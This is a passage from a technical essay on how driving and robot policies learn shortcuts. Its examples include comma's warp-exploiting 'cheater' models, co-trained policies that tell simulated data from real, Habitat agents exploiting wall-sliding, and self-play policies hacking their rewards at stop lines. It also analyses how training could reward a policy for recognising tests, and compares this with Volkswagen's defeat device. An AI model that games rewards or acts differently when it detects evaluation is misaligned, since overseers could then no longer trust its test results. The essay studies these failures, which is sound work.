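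As a partial remedy, they made the network predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues for moving or stopping. In a new town and new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to start again after stopping.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the previous action as the misleading input and gives the failure its common name, the copycat problem. Its method trains only on recordings, without trial runs, so it doesn't reintroduce a score. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports further improvement over earlier methods.

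In robot manipulation, a policy can also make too little use of its past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) studies diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random values. It finds that policies trained to predict a series of future actions do not capture how those actions depend on earlier ones. It adds past actions to the prediction target, which encourages the network to keep information that driving researchers had tried to suppress.

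*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) re-tested this and found that it does not reliably help. Part of the benefit came from a separate choice to take the image-processing layers from a policy with a short history and keep them fixed. The re-test used a somewhat different network, so it is not an exact replication. Researchers still lack a general rule for how much of its own history a cloned policy should use.

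*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts to large training sets that combine smaller datasets, each with little variety and very different from the others. Fleet recordings can have the same structure. If test drivers record in one city with one type of car, while customers record elsewhere with other cars, then the city, the camera and the driving style all vary together. A policy could then use the skyline to decide how large a gap to keep. The modest effects of observation on driving would be easier to learn, because many features of the image would distinguish test drivers' recordings from customers'.

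### Curation after failures

Engineers do not give every recording equal weight. With a weight wᵢ for each sample, the cloning loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-\hat{\tau}_i\rVert_1}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Discarding a sample sets its weight to zero, and recording a situation more often has the same effect as increasing its weight. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, collected more than 400 hours of simulated driving and kept 100 after automatic filtering.

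Some methods weight training samples using only the recorded actions, not test results. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) explain that because most driving is straight and steady, a policy trained for average accuracy may sacrifice rare, difficult maneuvers. One method in their survey sorts samples into ranges of steering angle and weights each sample by the width of its range divided by the number of samples in that range. If two equally wide ranges hold 9,000 and 100 samples, each sample in the smaller group counts 90 times as much as one in the larger group.

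Weights can also depend on how an earlier version of the policy performed. *AXE*, for example, added clips to cover its model's failures. If a car handles one junction on a test route badly, engineers may add 500 recordings of people driving through it. Gradient descent still only trains the policy to imitate those people, but the test result has determined which driving it imitates most. The improvement may carry over to similar junctions. If it doesn't, this is suite overfitting.

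Engineers can also filter recordings by the test's scoring rule. Suppose people on a test route keep gaps of 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 seconds equally often, and engineers discard every recording with a gap below 1.7 seconds because the test penalizes such gaps. The median gap rises from 1.8 to 2.0 seconds. If the engineers apply this filter to all their data, the policy learns to keep the longer gap everywhere. If they apply it only to recordings from the test route, the policy can learn to keep 2.0 seconds there and 1.8 elsewhere.

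The second filter would reward the policy for recognizing tests, even though the training algorithm only performs behavior cloning, because the engineers' selection of data acts as the reward that the loss lacks. There seems to be no published case of a driving developer filtering its data this way, but a developer could do so unintentionally by cleaning the data from its test routes more thoroughly than the rest.

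In July 2024, Business Insider published accounts from more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one anonymous. According to Electrek's (2024) summary, Tesla staff examined images and clips from chief executive Elon Musk's cars with particular care. They also gave "VIP" treatment to data from YouTubers and other high-profile drivers when looking for problems in Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. The software may therefore handle these people's routes better than other routes.

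A popular video of a drive works as a public test, so this practice could lead to overfitting to the roads that influential people use. However, the accounts describe how staff handled data and do not measure how the cars drove. Showing suite overfitting would require comparing these routes with similar roads that received no special attention. That comparison would not be enough to show dependence on a cue, because a car may drive well on Musk's usual route only because the training data covered its awkward junctions. A test for cue dependence would change what identifies the place, such as the shop signs, while keeping the road layout and traffic the same, and check whether the driving changed.

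### Why a cloned policy may drive oddly in a simulator

A policy trained only on real recordings first receives flicker, artificial textures or blurred edges when it runs in a simulator. In the earlier model of a gap a + b·c, the cue c is 0 in every recording, so the gradient on b is always zero and training leaves b at its initial value. The policy may well react to the rendering, but the recordings could not have shaped this reaction to suit the test.

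Cloned policies also handle unfamiliar input poorly on real vehicles. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a cloned policy that drove where its training data was recorded, but on different days. The obstacles had changed in type or position, and the vehicle could not avoid them reliably. Codevilla and colleagues saw that their policies reacted better to vehicles whose model and color were common in the training data, although the policies had not been rewarded for reacting worse to unusual ones.

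Even the random starting weights and the order of the samples can change how a policy drives. Two of Codevilla and colleagues' policies differed only in their random seed. In dense traffic in a new town, one collided more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. The second policy's training gave it no reason to learn to be cautious under test, though an observer who saw only that policy might suspect that it had.

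A policy that slightly misreads a rendered lane marking can also start to accumulate the steering errors described earlier. Tampuu and colleagues note that a policy has never seen how to recover if the recorded drivers always kept near the center of the lane.

When a policy drives differently under test, the usual explanation is unfamiliar input, but the recordings may also contain examples that teach the difference. A simulated proving ground could look enough like a real one to trigger the careful driving that test drivers showed there. Developers also often shift or rotate real camera images, as if the car had drifted, and pair them with steering that brings it back. Training on these images makes their visual flaws familiar, and the policy can learn to use those flaws as cues.

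## Imitation training that includes simulated images

comma ran into this problem around 2021, when it built a version of openpilot that steered without first detecting lane lines. Its engineers began with plain behavior cloning from road video. In a simulator, the network mostly predicted the right path but did not stay on it. comma explains why with a car that is 10 cm off the center of a long, straight lane. A person in that position would most likely keep driving straight, so the network predicts a straight path too, and nothing brings the car back to the center.

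To teach the network to recover from drifting, the engineers trained it in a simulator that warped each frame of real video to look as if the car had moved sideways. The warp treated everything in the scene as lying in the plane of the road, which works for small shifts but visibly distorts the image for large ones. Random noise pushed the simulated car around, and the network had to predict the human driver's path from each new view.

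The resulting model drove well in the simulator but did not recover from mistakes in a real car. A frame from the human's own path needed no warping, so the amount and direction of the distortion showed how far the car had to move, and which way. The model learned to measure the distortion because that was easier than learning where people drive. comma called such models "cheaters". A real camera never produces this distortion, so on the road the model always predicted that the car was already on the ideal path.

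### Why training favored the warp

The lane markings were still visible in the warped frames, so the model could have used them instead. A small calculation shows why it didn't. Suppose people's position in the lane varies around the center with a standard deviation of 0.2 meters, and the simulator shifts the car by a further distance d, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The network has to predict d, the distance back to the human's path. The warp reveals d exactly. The lane markings reveal only x, the car's distance from the center, which combines the shift with the human's own position. The best linear estimate from x is

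$$\hat d=\frac{\sigma_d^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_h^2}\,x=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\,x\approx 0.86\,x$$

where σ_d and σ_h are the two standard deviations. This estimate has a typical error of 0.19 meters, because the markings can't show whether the human was driving off-center. The warp leaves no error, so gradient descent favors it. On the road, if the car is half a meter off-center, a network that uses the markings moves it back by 0.43 meters. A network that uses only the warp doesn't move it at all.

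comma later replaced the flat warp with reprojection, which estimates the distance to each point in the image and redraws the scene from the new position. The images improved, but the shortcut remained. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, report that the remaining errors still depended on how far the new position was from the original one. comma's blog post of the same name, *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, traces these errors to wrong depth estimates, filled-in areas that the camera never recorded, and reflections and lighting, especially at night. comma usually kept the shifts below 4 meters to limit them.

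### Limiting what the features can carry

Comma tried to make the model insensitive to the simulator's flaws instead of removing every flaw. It first trained the image-processing layers on ordinary recordings, with no warped frames. These layers reduce each image to a list of numbers, called features, from which the rest of the network predicts the path. The engineers found that the features still contained information about the warp when the network ran in the simulator, so they trained the layers again with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

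In the usual form of this penalty, each feature is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ depend on the image. The loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{path}}+\beta\sum_i \tfrac12\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

where L_path is the error in the predicted path and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if every feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 whatever the image shows, but the features are then pure noise. Any feature that responds to the image incurs a cost, and training keeps it only if it reduces the path error by more than that cost. Detecting a warp doesn't reduce the path error on ordinary recordings. If β is too low, the features may still reveal the warp, and if it is too high, they lose useful detail about the road.

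comma then froze the image-processing layers and trained a new driving network on their features in the simulator. By the company's account, the result worked both in simulation and in real cars, and openpilot 0.8.3 offered it as an option.

Goff and colleagues' 2025 system limits the information more directly, by adding noise to the features until they can carry only about 700 bits. The maximum for n features with a signal-to-noise ratio S is (n/2)·log₂(1 + S) bits. For example, 1,024 features with a ratio of about 1.6 can carry roughly 700 bits.

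This limit alone can't keep information about the warp out of the features. Specifying a shift of up to 4 meters in either direction to the nearest 5 cm takes only about 7 bits, or 1% of the total. The limit can work only if other information about the road is more useful for the task that trains the features. In 2021, that task was predicting paths in unwarped recordings. If comma had trained the features on the shifted frames instead, encoding the warp would have been useful enough to justify the 7 bits. Freezing the image-processing layers was therefore as important as the penalty.

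*openpilot 0.11* explains that this remedy also limited how much comma could improve the policy, because any improvement risked more cheating.

### The learned simulator

comma's world model generates new frames and supplies the policy's target actions. To work out how a displaced car should recover, it receives frames from a few seconds in the future of the original recording, which show where the human driver went. The policy does not receive these future frames.

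The company introduced the world model in stages. According to *openpilot 0.10*, the world model provided the target actions for the 2025 release, while the images still came from reprojection. The engineers also passed the reprojected images through the world model's lossy image compressor and found that training on the less detailed images did not make the policy worse. In 2026, the world model also generated the images for version 0.11.

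The release note for version 0.11 claims that a policy "won't cheat" as long as it is smaller than the simulator, but it reports no test of this. Limiting the policy's size does little to stop it from using a cue that takes only 7 bits to express. Better simulated images help if their flaws are hard to detect or no longer predict the right action.

Giving the world model future frames could create a new link of this kind. The companion blog post shows generated video in which a traffic light turns green to match the future frame. If generated traffic also tended to make room whenever the human driver was about to change lanes, the policy could learn to wait for that before changing lanes. Sharper images would not remove such a cue, though no published result suggests that comma's policies have learned to do this.

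### What the 2025 results show

Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with policies trained on-policy in each of the two simulators. In closed-loop tests, they counted how often each policy returned to the lane center and how often it completed a lane change. Trajectory error measures how far the predicted path is from the path the human drove.

| Training | Lane centering | Lane changes | Trajectory error |
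|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy, recordings only | 5/24 | 8/20 | 0.361 |
| On-policy, reprojection | 24/24 | 20/20 | 0.369 |
| On-policy, world model | 24/24 | 19/20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest trajectory error failed most of the driving tests. De Haan and colleagues found much the same with policies that could see their past actions. On-policy training clearly taught recovery, and the two on-policy methods did about equally well, since they differed by only one failed lane change.

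The table can't show how much the 700-bit limit contributed, because it includes no policy trained with reprojection but without the limit. The driving tests also took place in simulation, where the 2021 cheaters did well too. These tests would expose a cheater only if the test images lacked the flaws it relied on.

comma also released both on-policy versions to users and measured how much of their driving 500 of them left to the system. A policy that never corrected its drift would have forced drivers to take over constantly, so continued use is some evidence against the 2021 failure. But engagement also depends on the roads people drive and how much they trust the system. The field data do not include the off-policy version, so they can't show that on-policy training improved road driving. They also don't compare a policy's behavior in the same situation in the simulator and on the road,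 so they can't rule out a subtler difference, such as a shorter following gap on the road.

### Why this was an artifact shortcut

The 2021 model's behavior depended on a test cue, and training had strengthened this dependence. With the car in the same position in the lane, the model steered back if the image was warped and drove straight on if it wasn't. But the training target was the human's path in every frame, so the model was not responding to a difference in scoring. It used the warp as an artifact shortcut to work out how far to move and in which direction. On the road, where images weren't warped, it measured a shift of zero.

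One could object that the targets differed between warped and unwarped frames. When a human driver was half a meter off-center, the target in the unwarped frame was to continue straight. When the simulator had put the car in that position, the target was to return to the center. A network that distinguished the two cases had a lower loss, as in the earlier calculation with two following gaps.

However, this difference comes from treating the human's path as correct by definition, and comma already applied that rule to all frames. Scoring every frame by the same rule would therefore change nothing here, although it would remove the incentive in cases where a model is rewarded for recognizing tests. One way to remove the shortcut would be to add random distortions, unrelated to the car's position, to every frame, which would break the link between the warp and the shift. The distortions would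 no longer help the model predict the path, but they would still reveal that the images came from a simulator, so a model that benefited from recognizing tests could still use them.

### Robot policies trained on both kinds of data

The warp revealed the right answer directly. In co-training, which trains one policy on a mixture of simulated and real data, a cue that distinguishes the two can be useful just because they require different actions. The most detailed evidence on this comes from robot arms.

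Wei and colleagues trained policies to push a T-shaped block to a target position, using images from two cameras. A person controlled the robot for the real demonstrations, while a planning program generated the simulated ones. They evaluated more than 40 policies on a real robot, in over 800 trials, and another 200 policies in simulation. With 50 real demonstrations, a policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and adding simulated data raised this to as many as 19. With 150 real demonstrations, a policy succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data.

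The researchers then used probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal activations, to test whether four of the real-world policies retained information about which kind of data they were processing. At the observation embedding, where the network first combines its inputs, the probes distinguished simulated from real data with 100% accuracy. At the final activation, just before the action, they were 74% to 93% accurate. Wei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned that the distinction matters for choosing actions.

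The probe results alone don't establish this. In the earlier calculation, the benefit of using a cue is proportional to q(1−q), where q is the share of simulated samples. The policy with the highest final probe accuracy, 93%, trained on 99.5% simulated samples (q(1−q) = 0.005), while the policy with the lowest, 74%, trained on 25% (q(1−q) = 0.19). The policies also differed in other ways, but the incentive to use the cue doesn't predict how well a probe can detect it. A probe near the output may also pick up the planned action, since a planning program pushes a block differently from a person.

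Experiments that changed the cue provide better evidence. Wei and colleagues replaced the real robot with a second simulator, which let them control each difference separately. When the two simulators had different physics, making them look the same lowered the success rate, and adding a label to the input that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics matched, making the simulators look the same improved performance. We would expect these results if the policies used the visual difference to adapt to the physics.

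The people and the planning program also pushed in different styles, so the policies might have used the cue to decide whose style to imitate. But their styles presumably still differed when the physics matched, and removing the cue helped in that case. Style therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. These experiments used only simulators, so they don't measure how large the effect is on a real robot.

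The policies also behaved differently in the two settings. In the second simulator, the block moved towards its target much as it did in that simulator's own demonstrations. On the real robot, one policy's actions mostly resembled the real demonstrations, even though it was trained on ten times as many simulated ones. It drew on the simulated data mainly in situations that the real demonstrations didn't cover. Wei and colleagues also tried exaggerating the difference between the two styles of action, but this did not improve on ordinary co-training.

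Imitation training on both real and simulated images is a form of domain adaptation, so it can produce a policy that acts differently in a simulator without any reward for passing a test.

### How much the features should overlap

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* offers an explanation of when mixing the data helps diffusion policies. In simplified form, the weight that the best-fitting policy gives to real data when it chooses an action is

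$$\hat w=\frac{w\,p_R}{w\,p_R+(1-w)\,p_S}$$

where w is the share of real samples in training, and p_R and p_S measure how closely the current situation matches the real and simulated samples. The match depends on the features, so three cases are possible. They are easiest to see with a car. Suppose 10% of the samples are real and show a following gap of 2.0 seconds, while the simulated ones show 1.0 second.

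- **Disjoint:** Real and simulated images produce completely different features. On the road, p_S is close to 0 and the weight on real data is close to 1. The car keeps a gap of 2.0 seconds, but it can't use anything it learned in the simulator, such as how to react when another car cuts in.
- **Overlapping:** Both kinds of images produce the same features, so p_R equals p_S and the weight is 0.1. A diffusion policy picks one of the two actions instead of averaging them, so on the road the car keeps the simulator's 1.0-second gap nine times out of ten.
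- **Structured:** Similar situations produce similar features, but real and simulated images remain distinguishable. If the real samples match 50 times as closely, the weight is 0.85. The policy mostly follows real examples, and simulated ones can help where real ones are rare.

The researchers trained policies on three tasks: fitting a nut, hanging up a mug and tidying a mug away. Each task had 50 demonstrations from the target setting and about 3,000 simulated ones. In most settings, policies succeeded more often when their real and simulated features were closer together, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. Yet a small probe could distinguish the two kinds of data with nearly 100% accuracy in every setting.

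Pushing the features apart made the policies worse. The researchers added a loss that was lower when the features revealed the domain, meaning which of the two settings the data came from. In tests between two simulators, average success fell from 0.52 to 0.47. It fell on all three tasks, as expected if the policies were moving towards the disjoint case.

There is weaker evidence that too much overlap is harmful. When the two simulators differed only in physics, the correlation between feature similarity and success could become negative. Policies trained on these simulators also did worse on two of the three tasks than policies trained on simulators that differed in both physics and appearance. Both results suggest that the visual difference helped the policies choose the right action.

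On the real robot, forcing the features together made no measurable difference. Over all nine combinations of task and mixing ratio, ordinary co-training succeeded in 104 of 270 trials, and two methods that force alignment succeeded in 105 and 103. Counting only the best of the three ratios for each task, the two alignment methods averaged 14.3 successes in 30 trials, compared with 15.3 for ordinary co-training. A method that aligned most of the features but also gave the policy an explicit domain label did better, and its stronger version succeeded in 147 of 270 trials.

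Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe co-training differently in *HyperSim*, writing that it encourages policies to learn features that are the same in simulation and reality. The probe results show that features can be useful in both domains and still reveal which one they came from. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) aligns the features, but only to overcome visual differences, and leaves differences in dynamics to future work. If the domains differ only in appearance, the policy can ignore which one it is in without performing worse.

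Some researchers add simulated data to training to make tests more reliable. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that robot policies trained on real data did poorly in simulated tests mainly because the images looked different. Training with a few hundred simulated demonstrations for a few hundred steps made simulated scores a much better guide to real performance. The demonstrations did not have to come from the test scenes or tasks. This training should reduce accidental differences in behavior caused by unfamiliar images, but it could create a new difference if the simulated demonstrations were consistently more careful than the real ones.

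### What carries over to driving

Differences between simulated and real physics probably matter less in driving than in pushing a block. Many driving policies output a planned path, and a separate controller works out how to follow it. The steering delays that comma adds in training should also keep its policy from relying on one exact steering response. Braking on a wet road could still require different actions in the simulator and in reality. In recent driving research, a more obvious difference is that simulated and real images come with different training targets.

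*RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy on simplified drawings of traffic scenes as well as camera images. The drawings show vehicles as colored boxes, usually against a black background, so they are easy to tell apart from camera images. Some drawings show the car away from the human's path, to teach it to recover. As in comma's simulator, only artificial images show a displaced car, but only 8,500 of the roughly 565,000 drawings in the full training set do so. The policy can therefore infer almost nothing from an image's style about whether the car needs to recover, whereas comma's warp revealed the exact distance.

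Feng and colleagues also try to remove the difference between drawings and camera images from the policy's features. They train a classifier to tell the two apart from those features, and train the policy's feature layers to make the classifier fail. They then match the features of each real image to those of a drawing of the same scene. Both measures reduced planning error on real images, which shows that alignment helped the policy use the drawings. It does not show that the difference was removed, because another classifier could still tell drawings from camera images using the same features.

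Adding the recovery examples left the score on the first version of NAVSIM unchanged at 92.5 but raised it on the second version from 32.5 to 36.9. The rendered views in the second version look nothing like the colored boxes, so the policy appears to have learned a recovery skill that doesn't depend on the style of the drawings. Because those views are still simulated, the result doesn't show how well the skill carries over to a real car.

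*SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the conditions under which training would reward a driving policy for recognizing a test. It reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. It then renders the scenes from displaced positions and mixes the results with real data. Real images come with the path the human drove, while a program provides the path for simulated images, either by retrieving a suitable human maneuver or by using PDM-Closed, NAVSIM's reference planner.

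The planner PDM-Closed drives differently from humans. In the NAVSIM results that Feng and colleagues list, it scores 86.9 for time to collision, compared with 100 for humans, and makes slightly more progress along the route. Tian and colleagues keep only the planner's better paths, which should narrow the difference. If any difference remains in comparable traffic, training rewards the policy for using the rendering as a cue. The training data has 237,000 planner-guided simulated scenes and 100,000 real ones. If training samples every scene equally often, the simulated share q is about 0.7, so q(1−q) is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25.

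One version of the method also uses different training objectives for the two kinds of images. It applies to planners that choose from a fixed set of paths by predicting how each would score:

$$L_{\text{real}}=\lambda L_{\text{im}}+L_{r},\qquad L_{\text{sim}}=L_{r}$$

Here L_im is the imitation loss, L_r is the error in predicting scores based on the NAVSIM v2 formula, and λ is a weight. Suppose the formula favors a following gap of 2.2 seconds where people keep 1.8. The real samples then favor a gap between 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, while the simulated samples favor 2.2. A planner that recognizes simulated images can satisfy both objectives better than one that doesn't.

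NAVSIM v2 also uses Gaussian splatting to render the second stage of its harder test, navhard. A planner that followed the scoring formula more closely in rendered images would therefore do the same in this stage. Training would then have rewarded the planner for recognizing the test, although the developers would not have intended it. There is no evidence that planners trained this way learned to do this. The imitation loss may have changed their choices too little to matter, or they may have learned to drive the same way in both kinds of images.

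Co-training raised scores by up to 8.6 points on navhard and by up to 2.9 points on navtest, which uses only real images, so at least some of the improvement carries over to real images. The benchmark results don't show whether the larger gain on navhard comes from better recovery, from familiarity with rendered images, or from driving differently when images look rendered.

Other developers avoid mixing the two kinds of images. *DriveZero* (2026) first trains a teacher by reinforcement learning on a structured description of traffic, without images. The final policy then learns from real camera frames, with target paths provided by the teacher. It never trains on rendered images, so it has no opportunity to learn a separate way of driving for them. It can still inherit habits the teacher learned in simulation, but it would show them on the road too.

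*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy on abstract drawings, then adapts its image-processing layers so that real images produce the same features as matching drawings. If this worked perfectly, the simulated and real features would overlap, and the policy would have no cue to tell simulation from real driving. Any mistaken habit learned in the simulator would then carry over to the road.

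No published study appears to have probed a co-trained driving policy to see whether it can distinguish simulated from real images. If the robot results carry over to driving, a probe would probably find that it can, even where the policy gains little from the distinction. A more useful test would show a policy the same street and traffic as a camera image and as a rendering, and measure whether it keeps the same following gap.

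## Reinforcement learning inside a simulator

Reinforcement learning gives a policy only a score for how its own driving turned out, whereas imitation gives it a target for every input, even when the images are simulated. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can therefore find strategies that score well but that nobody demonstrated or intended. Some of these strategies depend on flaws in the simulator and fail on the road.

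### One policy update

Training begins with a rollout, in which the policy drives in the simulator and picks each action at random according to its own probabilities. The simulator pays a reward for the result. The training algorithm then computes each action's advantage, which is how much more reward followed that action than the algorithm expected. The simplest update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

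where aᵢ is the action taken in situation sᵢ, Aᵢ is its advantage and η is the step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the action's probability, and a negative one lowers it. To set the expected reward, many developers run several attempts from the same starting point and take their average. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, for example, sample eight paths for each scene.

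Suppose the vehicles ahead never brake hard in the simulator. A following gap of 1.0 seconds then never causes a crash, and it earns a reward of 10 because the car makes good progress. A gap of 2.0 seconds earns 8. The policy chooses the short gap with probability σ(a + b·c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and the cue c is again 1 in the simulator and 0 on the road. When a and b are both 0, the policy chooses each gap half the time.

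In four rollouts, two with each gap, the average reward is 9. The short gap has an advantage of +1 and the long gap −1. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to a is 0.5 for the short gap and −0.5 for the long one. Multiplied by the advantage, it is +0.5 for every rollout. The gradient with respect to b is the same, because c is 1 in every rollout. With a step size of 0.4, both a and b rise to 0.2. The probability of the short gap rises from 50% to 60% in the simulator, and from 50% to 55% on the road.

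The car now tailgates more often on the road because of a flaw in the simulator, and further training will make this worse. No sample without the cue penalizes the short gap, so nothing lowers *a*. As in the earlier case of training in the simulator alone, a policy gains no reward by using the cue, because tailgating everywhere earns exactly as much as tailgating only in the simulator.

Training in a single simulator with a single scoring rule therefore favors a policy that exploits the simulator's flaws wherever it drives. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, followed the test's rule only when it detected a test.

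### What a policy can exploit

The reward function may itself encourage bad driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on driving. They judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which rewards behavior that usually accompanies good driving instead of rewarding the outcome. The shaped rewards encouraged policies to stay near the lane center, steer straight or avoid changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

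Another of their checks concerns risk. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for a completed trip, subtracts 10 for a crash and gives 0 if the car stays parked. A policy that crashes with probability p has an average reward of (1 − p) − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 1/11. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve therefore scores higher than a parked one. Knox and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks, which cover reward shaping, rankings that conflict with human consensus, and tolerance for risk.

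Simulated traffic can also teach bad habits, which depend on the kind of traffic. Log replay penalizes a car for slowing down even where a real driver behind would have braked. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained and tested policies in replayed San Francisco traffic. One policy trained on reward alone slowed down in an intersection, and the vehicle behind hit it. The paper also classified 40 failures of a policy trained on both reward and imitation. In 15 of them, the car had departed from the recording and a replayed road user then ran into it, compared with 6 of 40 failures for a policy trained only by imitation.

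Traffic that learns together with the policy can instead be too accommodating. In self-play, copies of the policy also control the other vehicles. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Pulling out in front of another vehicle is safe if that vehicle always yields, and the simulator may contain only vehicles that do.

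A learned world model could have both problems, along with others that no engineer wrote down. If its training video contains almost no collisions, it might generate a car that drifts aside whenever the policy gets too close. The policy would then collect reward for progress and never receive a penalty for crashing. comma's policies imitate target actions in their world model, so they don't search for reward. Waymo's inner loop does use rewards, and optimizing for reward tends to lead a policy towards situations that the simulator gets wrong in the policy's favor.

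### Sliding along walls

The most carefully measured exploit involves indoor robots. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train nine navigation agents for 500 million steps each in the simulator Habitat. Each agent had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. Habitat's default setting let an agent that hit a wall slide along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and game engines allow this because it makes control smoother for human players.

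The main score was success weighted by path length, or SPL. For one attempt it is

$$\mathrm{SPL}=S\,\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}$$

where S is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible path and p is the length of the agent's path. Habitat measured each step of p as a straight line from where the step began to where it ended, even if that line went through a wall. Agents learned to push into obstacles and slide around corners, which gave them shorter paths than a real robot could take.

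To test how well simulated scores predicted real ones, Kadian and colleagues scanned a room in their laboratory and made a virtual copy. In both the real room and the copy, nine agents drove five routes through each of three obstacle layouts, three times each, for 810 runs in total. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. A real robot stopped when it touched something, so they also repeated the simulated runs with sliding turned off.

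| Setting in the test simulator | Correlation for success rate | Correlation for SPL | Pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Sliding off | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

Both rows show the same agents, and only the test simulator changed, so the improvement came from a more informative test, not better agents. The researchers also tried eleven levels of motor noise, but the best setting had none, like the original, so sliding accounts for the whole improvement. They chose the setting using the same nine agents for which they reported the correlation, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new agents.

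The correlation was low partly because, with sliding on, all but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left little variation to compare with the real results.

The scores of individual agents cast some doubt on the idea that the agents had learned to cheat. Only three of the nine had trained with sliding on. In a larger set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered their SPL by 0.24 to 0.31. It also lowered the SPL of the other six by 0.09 to 0.25, although they could not have learned the exploit in training, so sliding evidently helps clumsy agents too. On the real robot, the three agents trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61 and the other six averaged 0.55. The groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise, so sliding may still have done harm. But these averages fit poorly with the claim by Kadian and colleagues that such policies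 "fail disastrously in the real world".

None of this requires an agent to recognize the simulator. An agent can push into a wall the same way in both settings, and only the wall's response differs. Sliding also differs slightly from an artifact shortcut, because it rewards a wrong action rather than revealing the right one.

A low correlation between simulated and real scores does not by itself show that a policy exploited the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) used the same measure for policies that learned from demonstrations and so had no reward to exploit. On four tasks for robot arms and hands, the correlation between a standard simulated benchmark and the real robots was −0.475. It rose to 0.895 when the researchers made the simulations more like the real set-up.

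After the wall-sliding result, the organizers of the Habitat navigation challenge turned off sliding for 2020. The winning SPL fell from 0.948 in 2019, for agents with a depth camera, to 0.21 in 2020, then recovered to 0.74 in 2021 (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*). The organizers had also removed the position sensor and added noise, so the fall doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Habitat still allows sliding by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) checked the code of several published methods and found that one, FGPrompt, trained and tested with sliding on.

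### Self-play without human data

Some driving policies train entirely on simulated reward. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system that *SPACeR* (2025) credits with showing that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies. This kind of training uses no human recordings, so it has no second standard that could reward a policy for acting differently on the road. Its main problem, which *SPACeR* also describes, is that policies that maximize reward can diverge from human behavior and may not coordinate safely with people. Copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works among themselves.

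*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* built on GIGAFLOW's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the developers eventually want to use them on real roads. The policies crossed intersections without collisions and nearly always turned from the correct lane in constructed scenarios. But they also ignored stop signs and hacked their reward at traffic-light stop lines, collecting it in a way the designers did not intend. They scored below GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks.

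All these faults appeared in simulated tests, as we would expect from the calculation, because nothing in the training would reward a policy for stopping at signs during a test and ignoring them elsewhere. Developers can find such faults in simulation, at least when the simulator contains the situations that trigger them. The excessive reliance on cooperation is harder to see in a simulator where everyone cooperates, so developers have a better chance of finding it if they run the policies in other simulators with other traffic.

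More varied training can remove some failures. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following rule. Policies trained by self-play on 10 maps caused collisions in 42.8% of tests, compared with 3.2% for those trained on 10,000 maps. Human data helped when there were few maps. With 100 maps, 30 minutes of demonstrations reduced the collision rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, although three hours reduced it only to 21.8%.

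### Reward in the simulator and imitation on recordings

Adding human recordings to reward training can create the conflict that pure self-play lacks. Lu and colleagues, a team from Waymo, Google and UC Berkeley, trained policies to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

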